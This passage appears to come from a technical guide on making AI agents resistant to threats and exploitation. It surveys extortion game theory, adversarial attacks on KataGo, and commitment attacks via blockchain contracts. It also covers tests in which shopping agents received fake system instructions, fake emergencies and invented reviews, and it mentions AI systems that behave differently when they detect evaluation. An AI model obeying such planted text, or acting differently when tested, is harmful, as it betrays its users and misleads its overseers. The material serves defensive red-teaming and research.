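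Another gang, Medusa, publishes its demands. *STINER* (2026), which describes a system for collecting information about such gangs from social media, reports that the median demand in the first quarter of 2025 was $320,000 and the highest was $4.0 million. It interprets these demands as high enough to put pressure on victims but low enough for them to pay.

Fitting a threat to its target includes choosing whom to attack. The University of Twente's *Ransomware* (2025), a summary of Meurs's later doctoral research, reports that companies with more than 250 employees face a 1.3% risk of a targeted attack each year and pay the highest ransoms. Smaller companies report fewer attacks, partly because they are less likely to go to the police. In the earlier example, too, a threatener with preparation costs targeted only those with enough to lose.

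Zhang and colleagues also model the bargaining that follows an attack. The most the criminals can get is what the data is worth to the victim or what the victim can pay, whichever is lower. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise victims to keep both figures secret, and propose a cryptographic procedure that finds a price acceptable to both sides without revealing either side's limit. They also cite an earlier model by Meurs and others in which criminals who are unsure how much a victim values its data demand less and earn less.

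The limit also changes during the negotiation. The longer a company's systems stay down, the more losses it suffers that recovering the files can't undo, so the files become worth less to it. A threatener who reads an agent's code in advance could work out the limit at every stage before making the first demand.

The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda suggests ransomware as a case study for threats between AI systems, but cautions that it is unclear how much such cases can tell us. One important difference is that ransomware attackers can't read their victims' decision procedures. They can estimate how much a company could pay from its revenue and insurance, but the victim decides whether to pay only after the attack, often with advice from specialists, and some refuse on principle. In the second Dutch study, 72% of victims did not pay. If the criminals had been able to read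 those victims' decision rules beforehand, they could have asked some of them for less and left the rest alone.

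## Searching for inputs that make the agent give in

A threatener who knows an agent's concession threshold can choose the best demand, but still relies on the agent's rule working as its designer intended. An opponent may do better by searching for inputs that make the agent give in when the designer wanted it to refuse. Anyone who can run a copy of the agent or analyse its code can do this in private. The designer can run the same search before deploying the agent.

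### Programs with a proof limit

CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Searching for longer proofs can protect it against a program that always defects, but not against DupocBot, which defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues proved in November 2026 that DupocBot exploits CupodBot whenever both have the same limit on proof length, however high it is.

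DupocBot defects because its search fails. To prove that it defects, CupodBot would have to prove, in at most *k* characters, that a search through all proofs of up to *k* characters finds nothing. Duclaux and colleagues use the program AntiBot to show that such a proof may not fit. AntiBot searches for a proof that it will defect against a copy of itself, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so it defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure within the same limit, there would also be a short proof that AntiBot defects, and AntiBot would have found it.

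A CupodBot with a far higher limit than its opponent's could in principle prove the failure by checking every string the opponent might have tried. But with an alphabet of 50 characters, even an opponent with a 100-character limit has about 10<sup>170</sup> strings to try.

DupocBot defects when its search fails, so an opponent gains nothing by being hard to analyse. Critch and colleagues point out that it also defects against opponents that would cooperate but whose code is too complex for it to verify. Two copies of DupocBot with too low a search limit earn 1 each instead of 2.

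A designer faces the same choice of default when an agent judges threats. In the earlier example, a threatener demands 6 and threatens a harm of 10. An agent that pays unless it can prove the threat is a bluff will lose 6 to anyone who hides a bluff in complicated code. The bluffer risks nothing, since it never has to carry out the harm. An agent that refuses unless it can prove the threat is binding loses nothing to bluffs, but it loses 10 if it fails to recognise a binding threat. A threatener who has read this agent's code will therefore make its commitment easy to verify and still collect 6.

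### Predicting what a short program will do

CupodBot cooperates by default, and Critch and colleagues proved that it never defects against an opponent that cooperates. Yet, because of Löb's theorem, two CupodBots with high limits on proof length defect against each other. This result is hard to foresee from the code, which looks generous.

Even people who study these programs get them wrong. Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". In an exercise marked "easy", they ask what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates, and answer that DIMCID cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a high enough limit on proof length, it defects against every program. A short proof that DIMCID defects would lead directly to a proof of the statement it searches for, because the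 statement's "if" part would be false. DIMCID would then defect. Since a proof of its defection would make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

Duclaux and colleagues had a computer check the results for twelve short programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program against a copy of itself. They settled 69 pairs. The other nine depend on an open problem about how long certain proofs have to be. To predict how such a program will behave, a designer should therefore work out its result against each likely opponent, and expect that some results will remain unknown.

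### Agents that simulate their opponents

Instead of searching for proofs, an agent can simulate its opponent and see what it does. If the opponent also simulates the agent, the simulations may never finish. The program described earlier cooperates immediately 5% of the time and otherwise copies its simulated opponent. When it plays a copy of itself, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. But if it only has time for a chain of 50, it will run out of time in 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%, of these games.

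The designer has to decide what the program does when time runs out. If it defects, each of the two copies will defect about 8% of the time. If it cooperates, an opponent can waste time on purpose and then defect, which gives the opponent 3 and the program 0 under Critch's payoffs.

An opponent may also behave differently in the simulation. TitForTatBot, one of the twelve programs, simulates its opponent's game against a program that always cooperates, and copies the opponent's move. Another of the twelve, OBot, cooperates only with programs that would cooperate with both an unconditional cooperator and an unconditional defector. When they meet:

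1. TitForTatBot simulates OBot against the unconditional cooperator. OBot cooperates with it, so TitForTatBot decides to cooperate.
2. OBot finds that TitForTatBot would defect against the unconditional defector, so OBot defects.

OBot gets 3 and TitForTatBot gets 0, although OBot contains no code for detecting simulations. It just treats the stand-in differently from TitForTatBot.

An opponent that can recognise a simulation can do this deliberately. Duclaux and colleagues note that if an agent sees only how its opponent responds to certain test inputs, the opponent can do anything on other inputs without the agent noticing. They see the same problem in AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them. TitForTatBot could simulate OBot's game against TitForTatBot itself instead of against a stand-in, but this would bring back the risk of endless simulation.

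### Attacks on the Go program KataGo

An opponent usually has to find a neural network's weaknesses by experiment, because the network has no proof limit to look up. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They could run its network on any position but didn't use its weights. They trained an adversary program by having it play a frozen copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It started by playing randomly against an early version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it improved.

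Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means without looking ahead. The adversary used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the repaired KataGo produced a different attack. The new adversary got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Neither adversary won by being better at Go, since both lose to human amateurs.

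One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else. People have since used it against several other Go programs. So an opponent can develop an attack on a system it can run and then use that attack against a system it can't run.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from positions with the attack under way. By May 2023 the ring adversary had almost stopped winning, but training the adversary further restored much of its strength. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries against later versions of KataGo. The table shows how often the adversaries won. "Visits" measures how much KataGo searched before each move, and a few dozen are enough for superhuman play with the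 later networks.

| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022 | Ring | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Ring, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Offer of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
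| May 2024 | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |

(The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. In the attack called "offer of two stones", KataGo needlessly gives the adversary two stones and then finds that the rules forbid it from recapturing.)

Tseng and colleagues also tried a more thorough defence, in which they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against. However, a new adversary, trained separately with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defence, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. The defence did help, since the same adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. But the last adversary from the nine rounds,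 which had trained for longer, still won 42% at 65,536 visits.

The researchers also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, a vision transformer, and the ring attack worked on that too.

Most of the successful attacks were versions of the ring attack that a human could easily handle. KataGo learned to defend against the versions it was trained on but not against close variants. A designer who finds an input that makes an agent give in should therefore expect related inputs to work even after the agent is fixed, and should repeat the search.

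### Manipulating agents that shop

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in a simulated market built largely at Microsoft. AI assistants bought restaurant meals or contractors' services for customers, and other AI agents represented the businesses. Each assistant was told to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price.

To test manipulation, the researchers had businesses put one of five kinds of text in their descriptions:

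- fake awards and certifications
- invented reviews and claims of popularity
- warnings that competitors might cause food poisoning
- a fake system instruction to choose this business
- a fake emergency message reporting that competitors were closed or under investigation

The researchers then compared how many payments the manipulative businesses received, out of a possible three, with the number for honest descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average was below 1 except in Gemini's result with the fake emergency message in the restaurant market. The paper says the average "dropped" to 1.6 there, but it presents this as a weakness, so it probably means that payments to the manipulative business rose to 1.6.

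GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable. They often sent all of their payments to whoever used the fake instructions. Ordinary marketing tricks also worked on them, and the two smaller models were especially susceptible to fake awards and reviews.

The most successful tactic was submitting a proposal first, which involved no deception. First proposals won between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, while third proposals rarely won. GPT-4.1 was the most balanced, choosing the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had resisted every kind of manipulative text, chose the first proposal every time in some conditions.

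These percentages don't show how much more a fast business could charge before the assistant looked elsewhere. A designer could find that amount, the assistant's concession threshold, by raising the first offer's price step by step. Suppose a customer values a meal at $40 and the average price is $20. Paying the fastest business $28 would cost the customer an extra $8, or 40% of the $20 benefit from buying at the average price.

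Other weaknesses were specific to certain models. When three identical businesses appeared in the search results, Qwen3-4B chose the one listed third 57.1% of the time in the restaurant market and 66.7% in the contractor market. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little preference. Longer lists also led to worse purchases. When the search in the larger restaurant market returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4.3% with GPT-4o. A business might be able to exploit this by filling the results with unsuitable listings.

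The manipulative texts stayed the same, and the businesses did not learn from failed attempts. Sonnet's good result is therefore weak evidence of how it would fare against a business that kept trying new messages until one worked. The businesses also had no way to harm a customer who refused to buy, so the experiment measured exploitation without threats. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

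### Testing an agent before deployment

A designer should test the agent exactly as it will run, with the same model, prompt, tools and time limits. The simulated attacker should have the same access as the real opponents on the designer's list, and should vary at least these things:

| What to vary | Example |
|---|---|
| The opponent's program | A bluff hidden in very long or slow code |
| The threat | The same demand, backed by harms from 0 to 10 |
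| The offers | One early offer at a high price, or a hundred unsuitable ones |
| The wording | Fake credentials, or text posing as instructions from the owner |
| Signs of a test | The same demand from an obviously invented company and from a realistic one |

Examples written by hand are an easy place to start. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, an automated method that searches for a varied set of situations in which an agent does badly. It is fast because it doesn't need to train an attacker. The variety is useful because training an attacker often leads to versions of the same attack, as it did with KataGo.

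The designer should also train a new attacker against a frozen copy of the agent, as *GARIP* (2026) does for agents that learn games by playing against themselves. The attacker's final score measures how exploitable the agent is. Matches between agents are a poor substitute for this test. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), card-game agents were closely matched when they played each other, but their results against a trained attacker differed by 28 points, though this comparison used only one training run per agent.

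The designer can score a concession by comparing what the agent gives up with what it would have given up in the same situation without the threat or trick. Suppose a purchasing agent normally pays $100 for a part. The designer tries 500 manipulative messages, and the agent pays $130 after 40 of them and $100 after the rest. The average concession is only $2.40. But if the agent always responds to the same message in the same way, a seller can use only the messages that work and gain $30 every time. The designer should record the largest concession and the message that produced it, as well as the average.

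Messages that seem to work need a second test. If the agent overpays at random 1% of the time, whatever the message, a search through 1,000 messages will turn up about ten false successes. A seller who can keep trying can also exploit these random errors, earning $30 per hundred attempts on average, which is profitable if each attempt costs less than 30 cents.

An agent may also score well because it does very little. *GARIP* warns that a passive agent can look robust in some games. In the marketplace experiment, manipulative businesses earned little from Qwen3-14B, mainly because it rarely managed to pay anyone. The designer should check that the agent still accepts reasonable offers.

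A proof about a short program can cover every possible opponent, as the proof that nobody can exploit DupocBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma does, but a search covers only the attacks it tries. Wang and colleagues point out that a trained attacker gives a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, meaning how far the best possible attacker could raise its own payoff above the game's minimax value. The designer should therefore report how much computing power the search used and how much time the agent had to think.

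KataGo's results after defensive training show that an agent can beat a known attack in every test game and still be vulnerable to a further-trained version of it. In one test, the original ring adversary won none of its 50 games against the May 2023 network, which suggests that its true win rate was below about 6%. After more training, the adversary won 47% of its games against the same network, even though KataGo now had 4,096 visits per move instead of 32.

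## Checking what an opponent gains by committing first

An agent that always picks its best reply can work exactly as designed and still lose to an opponent who commits first. A designer who knows how the agent replies can calculate in advance how much an opponent would gain by committing first.

### The leader's calculation

A leader who can read a follower's response function lists the commitments it could make, looks up the follower's reply to each, and chooses the commitment with the best result for itself. In the running example, the threatener can do 10 of harm at a cost of 2 to itself, and the target picks its best reply:

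| Threatener commits to | Target replies | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Harm unless the target pays 6 | Pays | 6 | −6 |
| Harm unless the target pays 9.99 | Pays | 9.99 | −9.99 |
| Harm unless the target pays 11 | Refuses | −2 | −10 |

Every demand below 10 works, so committing first is worth almost 10 to the threatener, and all of that comes from the target.

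Now suppose the target commits first and the threatener picks the best reply:

| Target commits to | Threatener replies | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying up to 9.99 to avoid harm | Demands 9.99 | 9.99 | −9.99 |
| Paying up to 5 to avoid harm | Demands 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Never paying | Makes no threat | 0 | 0 |

By committing to refuse, the target loses nothing. (If both sides commit before hearing of the other's commitment, neither table applies.)

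A designer should do the first calculation for the agent's actual response function, running a copy of the agent if its replies can't be worked out from the code. The number of commitments to try grows quickly with the number of actions the agent could take. If the opponent has four possible responses to each of ten actions, it can make 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, different conditional commitments, not counting commitments to respond with particular probabilities.

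### Commitments that depend on other commitments

The threats so far depended on what the target does. A commitment can also depend on what the target has committed to. Such commitments are possible in principle with smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that anyone can read and nobody can change once they are running.

Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach (2021), in *Game theory on the blockchain*, model this by adding "contract moves" to a game. They draw the game as a tree in which each branch is a possible move. A player with a contract move may first cut off some of its own later branches, as long as it leaves itself at least one move at every point where it has to choose. In the running example, the threatener cuts off the branch in which it walks away after a refusal.

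If only one player has a contract move, the result is the ordinary Stackelberg game, with a leader and a follower. If both have one, the first player's cuts can depend on the second player's, and the result is a reverse Stackelberg game. The leader announces how it will respond to each commitment the follower might make, so it can punish the follower for making the wrong one. Having the first contract move is never a disadvantage in this model, because a player can deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing.

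Suppose we change the running example so that the threatener must decide in the morning whether to do the harm, and the target can pay only in the afternoon. By the afternoon the target has no reason to pay, so the threatener gains nothing if only it can deploy contracts. Now suppose the target can deploy contracts too, and the threatener goes first. The threatener deploys a contract that does the harm in the morning unless the target has deployed a contract that will pay 6 in the afternoon. The target gets −6 if it deploys the payment contract and −10 if it doesn't, so it deploys it. The threatener could extort the payment only because the target could bind itself.

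A leader can also punish the commitment that was meant to protect the follower. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) illustrates this with the secret letters in which each new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike destroys the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister must then either bring on the attack by ordering retaliation or leave Britain without a deterrent by forbidding it. Similarly, a threatener that commits first can bind itself to harm any target that later adopts a policy of refusing to give in.

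### Which games resist contracts

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if giving the players contract moves, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The running example is not resilient, because both players get 0 without a contract and the threatener gets almost 10 with one.

A designer can use an algorithm by Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach to test a two-player game for resilience without trying every contract, provided both players can see all earlier moves. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the game and keeps a list of outcomes the leader can bring about. At a point where the leader moves, the leader can bring about any later outcome that the follower prefers to an outcome already on the list, because the leader can threaten the follower with the outcome on the list. The running time grows only with the number of points in the game tree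 times the number of possible endings. With three players and hidden moves, however, testing resilience to even a single contract is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every such game.

Landis and Schwartzbach proved that a game that resists contracts from several players also resists them from fewer. The reverse doesn't hold. They also describe a game in which one player uses a contract to threaten a second, at the expense of a third. The third player can cancel the threat by committing first to a counter-threat that would make it backfire. If the third player can only commit last, the threat stands, because by then carrying out the counter-threat would only hurt the third player.

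### Two escrow contracts

An escrow contract holds a buyer's money until the seller has delivered. Landis and Schwartzbach tested two escrow contracts that other researchers had designed for blockchains, and found that only one is resilient.

The vulnerable contract handles digital goods. The seller publishes a fingerprint of the file, and both sides pay a deposit. After delivery the buyer either accepts the file or disputes it, and in a dispute the contract compares the file with the fingerprint. A buyer who disputes a correct file loses the deposit. Suppose the price is 10, the deposit is 10 and the file is worth 25 to the buyer. If both are honest, the buyer gains 15.

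The attack works like the morning-and-afternoon threat. The seller deploys a contract that sends a wrong file unless the buyer has committed to dispute whatever arrives. Without that commitment, the buyer would receive a wrong file, dispute it, get the money back and end up with 0. A buyer who commits gets the right file but loses both the price and the deposit, which leaves 25 − 20 = 5. The buyer therefore commits to making a false complaint, which costs 10.

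The seller makes no more money than in an honest sale, so the attack appeals only to a seller who would hurt the buyer for no extra profit. The analysis assumes that all players would do this. In this version, the attack works only if the file is worth more than the price and the deposit combined, but in the original design, which lets the seller submit garbage, it works with any deposit.

Under the resilient contract, disputes go to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes. A seller who forced the buyer into a false complaint would risk the judge siding with the buyer. The threat is also weaker, because under the contract's conditions a buyer would rather go without the goods than lose a false dispute.

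### Competing vendors

Competition normally protects a buyer from paying too much. Landis and Schwartzbach use a model of cryptocurrency exchanges to show how a contract can remove that protection. They illustrate the model with a row of vendors selling popsicles along a boardwalk. The vendors stand for the block producers who will process the next batches of trades, and a popsicle stands for a completed trade.

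Each popsicle costs nothing to make and is worth 1 to the buyer, who starts at the first vendor. Each step to the next vendor multiplies the buyer's benefit by *d*. If *d* is 1, the buyer loses nothing by moving on, so any vendor who charged a positive price would lose the sale to a slightly cheaper one. The buyer therefore pays nothing and keeps the whole value of 1. If *d* is 0.9, the first vendor can charge 0.1, which leaves the buyer with 0.9, the same benefit as a free popsicle from the second vendor.

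Now let the first vendor deploy a contract before anyone else commits. It has three rules:

1. If any other vendor commits to a price other than 1, the first vendor gives popsicles away.
2. Otherwise, if the buyer commits to buying from the first vendor and making a side payment of 1, the listed price is 0.
3. Otherwise, the first vendor charges 1.

A vendor who undercuts the price of 1 sells nothing, because the first vendor's popsicles are then free and closer. The other vendors therefore lose nothing by charging 1. Once they all do, the buyer gets 0 from every choice and may as well make the side payment. The first vendor then gets 1. Competition would have left the buyer with at least 0.9.

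The scheme is weak because the others are merely indifferent about complying. The first vendor can give the buyer or the other vendors a small share to make them prefer to comply, but Landis and Schwartzbach concede that this fails if too many vendors need paying. The buyer would have an easier task if it could pay vendors to defect, a possibility the model leaves out. Paying a single vendor 0.1 to lower its price would trigger the first rule, and the buyer would get a free popsicle and be 0.9 better off.

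A contract can benefit the people it puts pressure on. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes a contract that lets one user get a transaction into the next block almost free and forces the other users into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users are better off, and the block producers lose the fees. The attack works when the highest bids are not much larger than the middle ones, and it applies to Ethereum's fee system as well as to ordinary auctions.

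In 2024, Landis and Schwartzbach believed that the attack on exchanges was not yet feasible, partly because most blockchains offered contracts too limited a set of instructions. They expected that new features might one day make it possible. The figures on sandwich attacks up to June 2026 don't settle whether that has happened, since they count a different kind of attack. A designer should therefore check what the particular blockchain allows now, especially whether one contract can act on the content of another. The first contract can do this without working out what the second will do. As Landis and Schwartzbach note, a threatener can name an exact contract and check only whether the target has deployed it, much as CliqueBot compares text.

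### Extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

Many agents learn from experience how to reply to a commitment, rather than having a fixed reply. The learning rule is then the response function, since it determines what the agent will do after any history of play. An opponent who knows the rule can choose its own moves to shape that history and so influence how the agent replies.

The best-known example comes from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, use payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. They found strategies that guarantee one player a surplus that is a fixed multiple of the other's, where a player's surplus is their average score above the mutual-defection payoff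 of 1. They call this multiple the extortion factor.

A strategy with a factor of 3 needs to remember only the last round:

| Last round (extortioner, opponent) | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next | Change from its last action | Its surplus minus 3 times the opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| C, D | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| D, C | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
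| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The third column treats cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. After mutual cooperation, for example, the extortioner's probability of cooperating falls from 1 to 11/13, a change of −4/26. A number that stays between 0 and 1 cannot keep rising or falling, so over a long game the changes average zero. The last column is 26 times the third, so it averages zero too. The extortioner's average surplus is therefore three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does and however much of the game it remembers.

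The opponent's best reply is to cooperate every time. The extortioner then cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and averages 41/11, or about 3.73, points per round, while the opponent averages 21/11, or about 1.91. If the opponent refuses and always defects, both averages fall to 1, a loss of 0.91 per round for the opponent and 2.73 for the extortioner.

Raising the factor to 5 would change the extortioner's best score to 3.94 and the opponent's to 1.59. As the factor grows, the extortioner's best score approaches 4.33 and the opponent's approaches 1, where cooperating would gain the opponent nothing. The extortioner faces the same limit as the threatener who can demand almost 10.

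Press and Dyson distinguish two kinds of opponent. An "evolutionary" player keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score, without considering how the other player might react. In their simulations with an extortion factor of 5, such players always ended up giving the extortioner the maximum score, though Press and Dyson did not prove that this must happen. A player who understands that the extortioner might change strategy can refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better deal, as in the Ultimatum Game. That works only if the extortioner is still watching. If the extortioner has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", refusing lowers the opponent's score without winning a better deal.

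### People and populations facing extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what their opponent was. Some students faced an extortionate program, and the rest faced a generous one, which also rewarded cooperation but was not designed to earn more than its opponent. The extortionate programs outscored the students, as the theory predicts. But students cooperated in only 34% of rounds against them, compared with 68% against the generous programs, so the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. By the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion had stopped cooperating.

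This result depends on what people believe about their opponent and how long they have to learn. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested 256 students against two of the same programs, a generous one and an extortionate one with an extortion factor of 3. Games lasted 60 or 500 rounds, and only some students knew they were playing a computer. Against students who knew, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 per round over 500 rounds and the generous one 2.26. In the last 60 of those rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it would have earned from mutual cooperation. In the 60-round games, the two programs did about equally well against students who knew. Against students who didn't know, the generous program earned more at both lengths.

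The students seem to have resisted extortion partly because they thought a person was treating them unfairly. A learning program that maximises only its own score has no such motive, so it would probably behave more like the students who had time to learn and knew their opponent was not a person.

People's success at extortion also depends on the situation. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that players tried to take more than an equal share, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down. Unequal power also favors extortion. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, players in the stronger position earned 27.1 cents on average if they extorted and 22.1 if they didn't. The weaker players matched with extortioners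 earned 16.1 cents.

Extortioners do badly against each other, since each holds the other's surplus at zero. In *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) simulated populations in which players copy successful strategies. Extortion persisted only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer with their settings. In larger ones it helped break up groups of constant defectors, and more cooperative strategies then took over.

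The outcome was different when the two players came from separate populations, such as a host species and the microbes living in it. Extortioners then never played each other, and the population that adapted more slowly came to extort the faster one. In one simulation, the slower population got more than 90% of the surplus. If the same holds for software, an agent that retrains every night on its results would be in a weak position against an opponent whose rules change once a year.

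### Agents that learn without regret

Computer scientists often judge a learning rule by its regret, the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by playing the best single action throughout. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much an opponent can earn against such a learner.

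Under mild assumptions, the opponent can earn at least very nearly its Stackelberg value per round, which is what it would get by committing first against a follower who picks the best reply. Against many common learning rules it can sometimes earn more. These rules are "mean-based", which means that they nearly always choose whatever action would have done best so far. Here is a lightly simplified version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the leader's payoff first:

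| | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader: Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader: Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But a follower who expects Bottom plays Middle, and no commitment earns the leader more than 0. Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total so far, with ties going the leader's way:

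1. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds. The learner plays Left, and the leader gets 0. Left's total reaches 5, Middle's falls to −500, and Right's stays at 0.
2. The leader switches to Bottom. After five rounds Left's total is down to 0, so the learner moves to Right.
3. Middle is now the better action, but its total needs 500 rounds to recover. The learner plays Right for the remaining 495 rounds, and the leader gets 2 each time.

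The leader earns 990, or 0.99 per round instead of 0. The learner earns about 0 in total, and no single action would have done better over the whole game, so its regret is close to zero. Yet it would have earned 495 more by playing Middle in every round where it played Right.

At every point in this game, the learner makes the choice that its past results support. A designer who tested only a frozen copy of the agent would therefore miss the weakness. The test attacker should play against the agent while it learns, for as long as a real opponent could.

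The remedy is a stricter standard, swap regret, which measures how much better the learner would have done by replacing one action with another every time it played the first, as with Right and Middle here. Deng and colleagues proved that a leader can't get more than its Stackelberg value against a learner with vanishing swap regret. The same is true against an ordinary no-regret learner with only two actions.

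In the running example, though, the Stackelberg value is almost 10. Suppose a threatener demands 9 in every round and always does the harm if the learner refuses. The learner gets −10 when it refuses and −9 when it pays, so any no-regret learner will come to pay nearly every time. If the learner refuses 20 times first, the threatener loses 40, which it recovers with five payments. A learner with low swap regret still gives in, although an opponent can't steer it into anything worse.

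Later work has found gaps in this limited protection. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the leader's advantage can take a very long time to disappear, and that games with private information or several stages need stronger conditions. According to *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026), an agent with a budget can't guarantee low swap regret because it never knows whether to spend now or save. A purchasing agent with a monthly limit has this problem.

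Learners that are each safe alone can still be manipulated as a group. Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, considered sellers whose pricing programs all face the owner of the marketplace. They proved that low swap regret for each seller is not enough to stop the owner from profiting by changing its behaviour over time. They constructed learning rules that prevent this without shared secret randomness, but the sellers have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. Nobody knows a fast way to do this for large games, and they proved that no fast alternative exists unless equilibria are easy to compute.

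Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that, unless P = NP, an opponent has no efficient method that always finds a nearly optimal plan against a known mean-based learner. But this is a worst-case result about nearly optimal plans. The two-step plan above takes almost no computation and still earns the leader 990.

An opponent who doesn't know the learner's payoffs must also discover what to commit to. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions if the learner is mean-based, but is far smaller if the learner has low swap regret. The safer learner is therefore easier to read, but it can also mislead. A proof in *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) describes a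 learner that acts as if it had different payoffs and punishes the opponent for playing the opponent's best commitment. The opponent gives up that commitment despite having correct advice to use it, and the learner keeps its swap regret low throughout.

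## When both sides try to commit first

The leader's calculation assumed that only one side was looking for a chance to commit. If both sides do the calculation, each has a reason to commit to a demand before it hears from the other, and their demands may add up to more than there is to divide.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls this a commitment race. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their situation came about, even if someone created it maliciously. He describes them as bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating, and as cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. The usual illustration is Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins,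 as long as the other driver sees it happen.

"First" refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to clock time. Suppose a buyer's agent will lock in its highest price in June, and a seller runs a copy of the agent in March to find out that price. If the seller adapts to what it finds, the buyer is the leader, even though it doesn't commit until June. A buyer that commits in January gains nothing from the early date if the seller locks in its own price without learning of the buyer's commitment.

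An agent that always adapts to the commitments it learns of gives others a reason to commit before they learn about it. It also has a reason to commit early, before it finds out something that would make it give in. Merely thinking about an opponent can make it give in, since it may work out what the opponent will demand. Kokotajlo points out that the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each one gains by committing while it still knows little.

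### Dividing 100

Suppose two agents have to divide 100. Each can lock in a demand for 60 or wait. An agent that waits accepts 40 if it finds that the other has locked in. If both wait, they split the 100 evenly. If both lock in, neither gets anything.

| | Agent 2 locks in | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 locks in** | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

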